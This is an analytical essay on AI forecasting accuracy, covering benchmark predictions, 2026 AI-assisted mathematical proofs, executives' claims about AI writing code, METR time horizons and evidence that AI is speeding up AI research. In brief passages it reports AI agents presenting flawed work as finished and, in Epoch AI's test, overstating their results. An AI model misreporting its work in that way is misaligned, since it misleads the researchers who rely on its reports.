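Musk, Helion and most carmakers named dates that proved too early. The people who forecast AI test scores had no product to sell, and some were paid more for greater accuracy. On the most closely watched tests, AI reached the forecast scores years before they expected. If a boom in computing is shortening AI timelines, we would expect this kind of error, because careful forecasters rely heavily on past rates of progress.

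### The MATH benchmark

MATH is a set of competition mathematics problems that a model must answer without a list of choices. The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt and his research group created it, and in August 2021 the best AI model solved 6.9% of the problems. That month the group opened a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays professional forecasters under a scoring rule that, like Brier's, rewards honest probabilities. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) describes the contest. Forecasters predicted the best scores on MATH and three other benchmarks as of June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025, and the group offered $5,000 in prizes for each benchmark.

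| Benchmark | Task | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams, high school to postgraduate | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognizing actions in video | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Classifying images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

The forecasters had not expected MATH scores to pass 50% until 2025, and Steinhardt had thought even that forecast surprisingly optimistic. Google released a model that scored 50.3% on MATH on June 30, 2022, the day the forecasts came due. If the company had waited a day, the miss would have looked much smaller.

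Forecasters gave probability distributions, and the MATH result fell in the far upper tail. The distributions were narrow partly because the platform capped how widely forecasters could spread their probabilities on some questions. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought the cap might have mattered for MMLU, but he was 90% sure that the MATH result would have been above his 95th percentile even without the cap. Steinhardt had also paid a forecasting group called Samotsvety about $2,500 for a MATH forecast, made with a tool that had no cap. That forecast was for 2026 and put Google's score of 50.3% at around the 75th percentile, so the group saw only about a one-in-four chance that four more years would produce a better score.

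A reader of Steinhardt's post suggested looking at how scores rose on earlier benchmarks, which would have helped the forecasters. On LAMBADA, an older language test, the best score went from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the test's publication. New benchmarks often improve in jumps because few people have tried them yet. When the forecasters made their predictions, researchers had tested only a couple of models on MATH. Those tests had not used step-by-step reasoning or taken the most common answer from many attempts, two techniques that Google's model used.

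Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for the second year. His follow-up, *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), compares them with those from Hypermind's forecasters, a 2022 tournament, and Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions. According to the review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), Steinhardt and the Metaculus users were the best calibrated, and Hypermind's forecasters underestimated progress the most.

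### A tournament with 169 forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the 2022 tournament from June to October. It recruited 89 experts, in AI and in other subjects that bear on threats to humanity, and 80 "superforecasters", generalists with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. Participants worked in teams, exchanged written arguments, and earned rewards for accurate forecasts and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the four-month tournament barely changed either group's views on the long-term threats.

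By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had come due. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to the results that AI achieved. QuALITY tests reading comprehension on long texts. The International Mathematical Olympiad is an annual contest for school students, and AI systems performed at gold-medal level on it in July 2025.

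| What AI achieved | Experts in the field | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Gold at the Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Over all 38 questions, which also covered weapons and climate technology, the two groups were about equally accurate. Neither group's individual forecasters beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and the two rules do well on such questions. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts, but not clearly more accurate than extending the trend.

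### Did forecasters miss the computing or its effect?

The tournament also included questions about computing itself. These help show whether forecasters underestimated how much computing developers would use, how much it would improve their models, or both.

The median superforecaster expected the most expensive training run up to the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, and the median expert $60 million. Hadshar's post with the institute, *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, compares these figures with Epoch AI's estimate of $60 million for the largest run of 2023. By that estimate, spending reached the experts' figure a year earlier than they forecast. The superforecasters and Epoch AI disagreed more about growth after 2024. The superforecasters' medians imply that spending would double every 8.4 years, which puts the largest run of 2050 at about $300 million. At the growth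 rates Epoch AI considers likely, 34% to 91% a year, the cost would rise from $60 million to $300 million in two and a half to five and a half years.

Forecasters were also too pessimistic about the price of computing. Hadshar reports in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* that by 2023 a dollar already bought more computing than the tournament's 90% range allowed for 2024. Some participants had started from outdated prices and so unknowingly predicted that computing would become more expensive than it already was. The superforecasters expected its price to halve every 4.1 years. Combined with their spending forecast, this implies that the computing used in the largest run will grow by about 29% a year between 2024 and 2050 (1.086 for spending × 1.184 for price), whereas it has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. An average over 26 years should be lower than the rate in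 a boom, but this gap is very large.

These forecasters knew about the trend but thought it had ended. Several teams wrote that training costs had been stuck at around $10 million for years, that technology companies were cutting spending, and that language models were running out of text to learn from. One team calculated that the largest training run of 2021 would have cost between $200 million and $1.5 billion if an earlier trend had continued, and noted that training the language model GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million. That trend had indeed broken, but the forecasters mistakenly expected very little growth afterwards.

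Underestimating the growth of computing explains only part of the error. The experts' median for spending was close to Epoch AI's figure, yet experts gave the Olympiad gold less than a 10% chance. (The two groups of experts only partly overlap, because few AI specialists answered the spending question.) Hadshar's other calculation also suggests that forecasters doubted what computing could do. It uses Epoch AI's model, which turns computing growth into a date for "transformative AI", defined in the tournament's survey as AI that makes the world economy grow by more than 15% in a year. The model gives a 76% chance of transformative AI by 2070 with Epoch AI's own inputs and 53% with the superforecasters' inputs. When the institute asked the superforecasters directly, their median answer was 3.75%. Their lower figures for spending and efficiency therefore account for 23 points of the difference,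 and their rejection of the model accounts for about 49. They may yet be right to reject it, since extra computing could produce excellent test scores without 15% growth.

### Mathematics in 2026

Low forecasts for AI in mathematics did well until 2025. On the question *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems* (clearthis and Caracoa), Metaculus users gave AI a 1% chance of solving one before July 2025, and no AI did. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of the seven problems, and mathematicians had solved one by then.

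Results then came quickly. On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* reported that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, disproved the Jacobian conjecture with one of the company's models. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for how fluids move. Scientific American reported that it was the second Millennium problem anyone had solved. In October OpenAI proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a step toward the full Riemann hypothesis, and released 706 significant results at once.

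On November 20 Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had developed with Claude, Anthropic's model. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero, and mathematicians use it to estimate how regularly the prime numbers are spread. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) reports that two independent groups of Lean specialists confirmed the proof the next day. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, had never expected to see even the weaker quasi-Riemann hypothesis proved in his lifetime.

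LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Bazir's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030* gives their median for 2030, and Tetlock and Karger's *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gives their median for 2040. Two entries in the table are from play-money markets, *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem* and *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028*. The Metaculus entries without a year for Riemann are from isinlor's *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI* (2020) and Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024).

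| Forecast made in | Who | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jul 2025 | Play-money traders | AI solves a Millennium problem by the end of 2029 | 31% |
| Aug–Sep 2025 | Expert panel | AI solves one, or helps substantially, by 2030 | 20% |
| Aug–Sep 2025 | Expert panel | The same, by 2040 | 60% |
| Nov 2025 | Metaculus users | AI solves the next one to fall | 38% |
| Feb 2026 | Play-money traders | People and AI together prove Riemann by 2028 | 20% |
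| Jun 2026 | Metaculus users | AI working independently solves one | Dec 2035 |
| Jul 2026 | Metaculus users | Proof of Riemann | 2040s |
| Oct 2026 | Terence Tao | Proof of Riemann | "maybe 2050" |
| Nov 2026 | Metaculus users | Proof of Riemann | about 2035 |

Zvi Mowshowitz collected the last three forecasts in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, gave his date 35 days before the proof. He had said in March that a proof would probably need a new type of mathematics or an undiscovered connection, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Even after the Navier–Stokes result, superforecasters gave only a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026.

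Between July and mid-November, Metaculus users moved their expected date for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis at least five years closer, but their forecast was still about nine years too late. Mowshowitz notes that many users do not keep their predictions current, so those who were paying attention probably expected a proof sooner than the site showed. The question about AI working independently had only 17 forecasters. In December 2024, the mathematician Daniel Litt accepted an even-money bet that nobody would prove the hypothesis by the end of 2026, and lost $200.

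How badly some of these forecasts did depends on their wording. Alpöge steered Claude toward a promising approach before it outpaced him, so the proof meets the panel's condition that AI help substantially, but arguably not the Metaculus condition that AI work independently. The Metaculus question and the Riemann market also require publication after peer review, and reviewing the proof's 17 million lines could take a long time. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to award Alpöge the prize, because it wrote the rules before AI could do such work.

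Alessandro Maria Masullo, working without AI, had shared a draft of a rival proof, more than 900 pages long, with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. He says it is far from ready and has a number of problems. If it holds up, the forecasters underestimated human mathematicians as well as AI, and AI brought a proof forward by much less than nine years.

### Milestones that came later than expected

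This list of surprises is as biased a sample as the list of Musk's predictions, so forecasts that erred the other way should be considered too. Hypermind's forecasters expected faster progress on altered images than occurred. In the institute's tournament, both groups were too optimistic about green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tons that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Both groups made these forecasts about physical equipment in the same months that they underestimated progress in software.

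AI researchers have predicted some AI milestones too early and others too late. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the median dates from a survey of researchers for a long list of tasks, and found six that AI reached later than expected and six that it reached earlier. For example, the researchers had expected AI to handle telephone banking as well as a person by 2022, but the article's author judged that it still could not. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, which covers 259 questions, found weak evidence that users had expected more progress than occurred. A study by the funder Open Philanthropy of a Metaculus tournament on AI found no bias in either direction, but the forecasts there barely beat chance.

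Forecasts made a year ahead have sometimes been very accurate. In a survey for 2025, the median forecaster expected the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, to reach 40% by the end of the year. It reached 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, though the same forecasters underestimated progress on Cybench, a test of computer security skills. At least one forecast for 2026 may have been too cautious. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) revisits a January prediction that AI would be unable to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. Within months the author thought the prediction had failed, but after a closer look found the case more ambiguous.

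The forecasts that put AI milestones too late were therefore mostly about written tests and mathematics since about 2022, rather than AI in general. In these areas, a computer or an answer key can check the result. The forecasts were furthest off when they covered several years.

### What one resolved question can show

On the halved version of the Brier score, a forecaster who gave 5% to an event that happened gets (1 − 0.05)² = 0.9025, and one who gave 50% gets (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25. (Musk's 1.82 was on the full scale.) The second forecaster has a far better score, but may simply say 50% about everything.

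Suppose both gave the same answers to 20 questions. The second would score 0.25 whatever happened. The first would average

0.0025 + 0.9p,

where p is the share of the events that happened. If one event in 20 happened, as a forecast of 5% implies, the average would be 0.0475. The two would tie at p = 27.5%, so the forecaster who said 5% would do worse only if six or more of the 20 events happened. One embarrassing miss in 20 is what a good forecaster who says 5% should expect.

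A single question can change how much to trust two forecasters who disagree. Say one gave an event a 50% chance and the other gave it 5%. If the event happens, the odds in favor of the first forecaster are multiplied by ten (0.5/0.05). If it doesn't, the odds move toward the second by a factor of only 1.9 (0.95/0.5).

The four AI results in the institute's tournament are a slightly larger sample. If the results were independent, the chance of all four was about 3 in 100,000 by the superforecasters' probabilities and 2 in 1,000 by the experts'. But they were not independent, because better language models contributed to all of them. If they were as closely linked as possible, the chance of all four would equal that of the least likely, the Olympiad gold, which was 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. The evidence therefore favors the experts' view of AI by a factor of between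 4 and 65. It doesn't show whose view of longer-term risks is better, because the institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the 38 questions and opinions about the risks by 2100.

A single accurate forecast can also mislead. On July 20, 2026, a writer called Myk posted an imagined chronology in which the Riemann hypothesis fell on November 21, one day after it actually fell. In the same chronology, Gödel's theorem, which mathematicians proved in the 1930s, fell the following February.

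Mowshowitz thinks that bettors have overreacted to the Riemann proof. Within a week, the price of a bet that somebody would resolve P versus NP before 2028 went from 5% to over 50%. This Millennium problem asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Superforecasters had put the chance of another Millennium problem being solved in 2026 at 10%. Given that estimate, Bayes' rule would allow a rise from 5% to at most 50% (0.05/0.10) once one was solved. Even that would require every path to resolving P versus NP before 2028 to run through such a result in 2026. A better reason for the rise may be that 5% was too low to begin with, as Mowshowitz also thinks.

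## Software and AI research done by AI

Claims about how much software or research AI produces are harder to verify than the Riemann proof, which anyone with a computer can check. This is because the companies making the claims hold most of the evidence and usually choose the definitions. Executives have still attached dates to several such claims. The table gives each one two scores, one on a generous reading and one on a strict reading.

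| Who, and when | Claim | Due | Generous reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, Mar 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | Jun–Sep 2025 | Met inside Anthropic | Missed |
| Amodei, Mar 2025 | AI "may" write essentially all code | Mar 2026 | Can't fail | Missed |
| Altman, Jan 2025 | The first agents "join the workforce" | Dec 2025 | Met by coding agents | Missed |
| Altman, Oct 2025 | AI research intern | Sep 2026 | Met | Not met |
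| Amodei, Jan 2026 | AI does all software developers' work | Jan 2027 | Possible at a few companies | Very unlikely |
| Altman, Oct 2025 | AI researcher | Mar 2028 | Open | Open |

### Ninety percent of the code

On March 10, 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said at a Council on Foreign Relations event that he expected AI to write 90% of all code within three to six months (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025; Fortune, 2025). He said that within twelve months AI might be "writing essentially all of the code", though programmers would still have to specify what they wanted.

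The first claim was far off if it meant all the world's code. Simone Daniotti and colleagues estimated that AI wrote about 30% of the Python functions that American programmers posted to GitHub at the end of 2024. In October 2025, just after the six months ended, Alphabet told investors that AI was generating nearly half of Google's code. Google builds these tools itself, so the share at ordinary companies was almost certainly lower. Amodei said the same month that AI was writing 90% of the code at Anthropic and some of its customers.

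A high share of AI-written code is also easier to reach than it sounds, because AI adds code as well as replacing what people write. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If they had still written as much code themselves as before, AI would have written 87.5% of the total without replacing any human work.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, estimated how much eight times as much code increases research output. In one simple economic model, if coding accounts for a share *a* of research, eight times the code multiplies research output by 8ᵃ, which is 2 if coding is a third of the work and 2.8 if it is half. Every model Kwa tried gave more than a twofold gain, assuming that today's lines of code are as good and as concise as the old ones. Others at METR disagree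 with him. If half of the new code were padding, the multiplier for a one-third share would fall to about 1.6.

### All the work of software developers

Kahn (2026) reports in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* that Amodei said at Davos in January 2026 that AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year. Amodei's own wording was looser, that a model doing "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do might be six to twelve months away. The twelve-month deadline is about six weeks off, and whether the forecast proves right will probably depend on whether it is judged by "most" or "all".

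OpenAI published the most detailed evidence on November 18, 2026. Its *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* estimates how often its agents finish a researcher's task without help. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) and OpenAI itself give these rates:

| Type of task | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
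| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code to run finished models | 25% |

The bottom two rows are the closest to ordinary software engineering. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported that researchers also complained that work the agents presented as finished could contain serious mistakes. Infobae (2026) reported that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, meaning that it could do most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervised. No task that Anthropic measured ran entirely without people. Google DeepMind said in October that about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

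### Agents in the workforce

In a January 2025 essay, Sam Altman wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies". The first prediction came true in a loose sense, since OpenAI, Anthropic and others sold coding agents that year and many programmers used them daily.

OpenAI's staff are a fair test of the second half of Altman's forecast, since few people had better access to agents. OpenAI reports that its median researcher used coding agents only modestly at the start of 2026, and that agents worked fewer total hours than people until June. By mid-August the median researcher was using over $600 of agent time a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and by October $2,400. This suggests Altman's date was about half a year too early for OpenAI and off by more for most other companies.

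A stricter test is whether an agent can do an employee's job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's daily work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees.

### The research intern and the researcher

The research intern that OpenAI announced in September was supposed to handle some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The November figures cover shorter tasks. In October, agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks on their own. Success falls with task length, so the rate for a three-day task is presumably lower still. But an intern works under direction, and OpenAI never promised that this one would work alone.

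In one internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having the help of a mid-career engineer equipped with a 2024 model. This is a more demanding test than a comparison with an intern. However, the sample was small, and the respondents were judging their own company's product.

Fortune reported that the "legitimate AI researcher" due by March 2028 would choose its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. Agents do this part of the job least, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of the text OpenAI's agents produced between January and August. Researchers credited people with every central idea they named for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of the staff who work on pretraining (the stage in which a model learns to predict text) described developing ideas in conversation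 with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said their own idea only worked well after Codex suggested a change. The November account shows a little progress toward the 2028 goal in one part of the company.

### METR's time horizons

METR's measurements don't depend on an executive's wording. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR first estimates how long a human expert takes on each task, then has the model attempt the same tasks and fits a logistic curve to the results. One way to write that curve is

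p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours, h is the time horizon, and k controls how fast success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%.

In March 2025 the best model had a horizon of about an hour, and horizons had been doubling about every seven months. At that rate, the best model's horizon would be about seven hours twenty months later. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

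| Doubling time since March 2025 | Horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| 7 months (the old trend) | 7 hours |
| 4.2 months (needed to reach 27 hours) | 27 hours |
| 3.6 months (the new estimate) | 47 hours |

The new doubling time and the new horizon are inconsistent if both start from one hour in March 2025, partly because METR changed the tasks. The original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, as METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explained, so they could not precisely measure a model that succeeds at most of them. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. METR's November update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, so a 27-hour horizon on those is not directly comparable to a one-hour horizon on the originals.

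Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. He found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises roughly as METR assumes. The best models had passed 30 minutes by March 2025, so the flat stretch doesn't explain the later growth.

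ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, looked instead at the human times, which METR treats as exactly known even when few people tried a task or nobody finished it. Allowing for that uncertainty changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error that large, the November result of 27 hours could be as low as 12 hours, still well above seven hours.

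Insiders also found the pace hard to judge. In early 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, compared with a little under 20 on the old trend. A month later she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that her software forecasts already felt "much too conservative". In November the best public models had a measured horizon of 27 hours, close to the forecast she had given up on, though on different tasks.

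METR also tested models on work that a computer can't grade. The models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Designing an evaluation is much closer than fixing a bug to the work OpenAI wants from its 2028 AI researcher.

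### Horizons on real research tasks

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's benchmark greatly overstates what AI can do at work, and that the gap is widening. OpenAI's November figures allow a rough check. Putting its two success rates into the curve above gives the horizon on tasks that OpenAI's researchers actually handed over to AI, with each group of tasks placed at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours).

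| Month in 2026 | Success on 2–4 hour tasks | Success on 4–8 hour tasks | Implied 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 23% | 13% | about 50 minutes |
| October | 46% | 35% | about 2 hours 15 minutes |

The October horizon is about a twelfth of METR's 27 hours. It doubled in roughly five months, slower than METR's 3.6 but faster than the old seven. At an 80% success rate, the threshold Naam prefers, the same curves give 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, almost no growth. (That estimate lies far below the range of the data, so it deserves little weight.)

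Naam is right about the level. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a way to mark the answer, while a researcher's request may depend on half-remembered decisions and undocumented code. His point about growth is weaker, because OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they delegated as the agents improved. Success rates would understate progress if researchers began delegating harder work, and overstate it if they learned which requests to avoid.

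### How much faster three companies are moving

Agents could write most of a company's code without speeding up its research, so a better test of speedup is whether the company's models improve faster than before. Epoch AI combines many benchmark scores into a Capabilities Index, and companies have built internal versions of it.

| Company | Comparison | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Since October 2025, against March 2024 to October 2025 | 1.9 times |
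| OpenAI | 16.4 points a year since August 2025, against Epoch AI's 14 since late 2024 | about 1.2 times |
| Google DeepMind | Its own index over time | None significant |

The table can't be used to rank the companies because the baselines differ. OpenAI is compared with the field as a whole, which was itself speeding up, while METR compared Anthropic with its own past.

The Anthropic figure comes from four METR researchers who spent 11 weeks inside the company and published their findings on November 5, 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for the change in benchmark growth. METR's overall range for the speed-up is wider, at 1.3 to 3, and it attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. On that estimate, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and the speed-up without it would have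 been about 1.2 times.

Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it, including the evidence METR found most convincing, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of its successors.) Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the data could have helped competitors. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said "it's hard to say exactly how much", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). METR depends on Anthropic's permission for access, which gives it some reason to be gentle, but the finding was not gentle.

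The result also depends on data points from three unreleased models that Anthropic trained between July and October. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is much less clear without them. He notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Anthropic's result is well above that range, and OpenAI's falls within it.

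In October, Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code, yet its index had risen at a steady rate, which is hard to reconcile with the view that coding is what holds research back. When one model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, the company credited more compute and more investment in its organization. By late November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Seven weeks is a short time for such a large change, and he gave the interview during a run of product launches.

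Staff opinion is weaker evidence than any of these indexes. Anthropic employees with access to its best internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, yet the company's measured progress had not quite doubled. In its May review of Anthropic's risk report, METR had already criticized the company for relying on such surveys. METR (2026) listed problems including small samples, coarse questions and leading framing, and cited METR's earlier research showing that people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up.

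OpenAI asked a better question. It asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. If research output depends on compute to the power β and on people to the power 1 − β, the two answers agree when

0.7^β = 0.6^(1−β),

which gives β of about 0.59. Either loss then cuts output by 19%, so the agents must raise it by about 23%. The model is crude, and people may care less about losing colleagues they never work with, but the answer is near the 1.2 in the table and nowhere near 12.

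### Pretraining

OpenAI opened another record on November 22, 2026. During pretraining, a model's loss measures how poorly it predicts text it has not seen. It is the average of −ln p over all the words or word fragments in that text, where p is the probability the model gave to each one coming next. Perplexity is e raised to that average. A perplexity of 4 means the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Lower is better for both.

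OpenAI's models barely improved in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Most of the company's progress in those years came from later stages of training and from models that reason step by step. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and the gap between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2 is very large. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) calculates that pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

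More compute alone would not produce that pattern. Under the usual scaling laws, each tenfold increase in compute reduces loss by less than the one before, so METR would have expected a slowdown. OpenAI's total capacity roughly tripled in both 2024 and 2025, but its pretraining results hardly improved. The company may have used that capacity for other things, and it may be putting much more compute into pretraining now. Better data and more efficient methods could also explain the pattern, and agents could have helped with both.

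The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artifact of measurement. OpenAI admits that it tested the models on a small amount of text. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, it also changed how it splits text into fragments, which can shift the scores. That change came well before 2026, so it could distort the flat years but not the recent drop.

### When experiments need chips

Whether agents can keep speeding up research depends partly on whether they can substitute for compute. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) tested this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on four AI developers from 2014 to 2024. In one version of their model, researchers and compute were good substitutes, so a company short of chips could make up for it with more research labor. In another, which accounted for the growing size of the experiments researchers need to run,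 the two were complements, so extra researchers added little without extra chips. The data could not settle which version was right. If the second is, more agents would also add little without more chips.

METR saw no sign at Anthropic of a bottleneck large enough to stop progress, but Anthropic redacted that analysis too. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. That does not rule out a contribution from compute, which was still growing and which agents and small experiments use heavily outside the big training runs. OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" that may matter more as agents remove other obstacles.

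METR has also compared the cost of AI research done by agents and by people. In a contest called the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, and since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that each 1% gain takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each for compute and running costs and had them try to improve on a record from March 2026. Two made real gains, of about 1% and 1.5%. In the best case, agents were more cost-effective than people only up to a budget of about $3,300, and the weakest models were not more cost-effective at any budget. The human estimate is very uncertain, and the agents started after volunteers had found most of the easy gains.

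Epoch AI's October test, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), gave models thousands of dollars' worth of experiments and asked them for a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method. A shortage of compute is an unlikely explanation, since a better method existed and the first two models didn't come close to it. The failure looks more like the weakness in choosing ideas that OpenAI's researchers describe.

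The agents' own compute use is easier to measure. Agent time per OpenAI researcher rose elevenfold between May and October, to 5.7 eight-hour days per calendar day. The heaviest tenth of users used about $23,000 a day or more at list prices, twice as much as in September. All of this work runs on data center chips that OpenAI also needs for its experiments and customers.

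## Human-level AI

The leaders of several AI companies expect human-level AI, usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), within about three years, although the agents at OpenAI and Anthropic still need people to choose what to research. These leaders define AGI differently, so two people who name the same year may be predicting quite different systems.

| What the AI must do | Who uses the definition |
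|---|---|
| Outperform people at most economically valuable work, with a high degree of autonomy | OpenAI |
| Show every cognitive ability people have, including the creativity of great scientists and artists | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind |
| Be smarter than any one person | Elon Musk |
| Do Nobel-level research in several fields | Dario Amodei, Anthropic |
| Carry out most professions at least as well as a typical person | Expert survey of 2012–13 |
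| Outperform people at every task | Expert surveys of 2022 and 2023 |

Hassabis sets the highest bar of the four executives. He requires an AI to have all the cognitive abilities, "And I mean all", as Kahn reported from Davos in January 2026. Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026) describes his proposed test, which is whether an AI that knew only what people knew in 1901 could make Einstein's discoveries of 1905. The test is clear but hard to run, because far less text survives from before 1901 than today's models learn from. Musk does not offer a test for what he calls "smarter".

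OpenAI's definition doesn't specify what "most" means or whether the work includes plumbing and nursing, which would require good robots. Hendrycks and colleagues tried to replace such wording with a number by scoring models on ten abilities that psychologists use to describe human intelligence. GPT-4 scored 27%, and GPT-5, released 29 months later, scored 57%. At that pace a model would reach 100% in early 2029. That is probably too optimistic, because the models had made almost no progress on some of the abilities, such as long-term memory.

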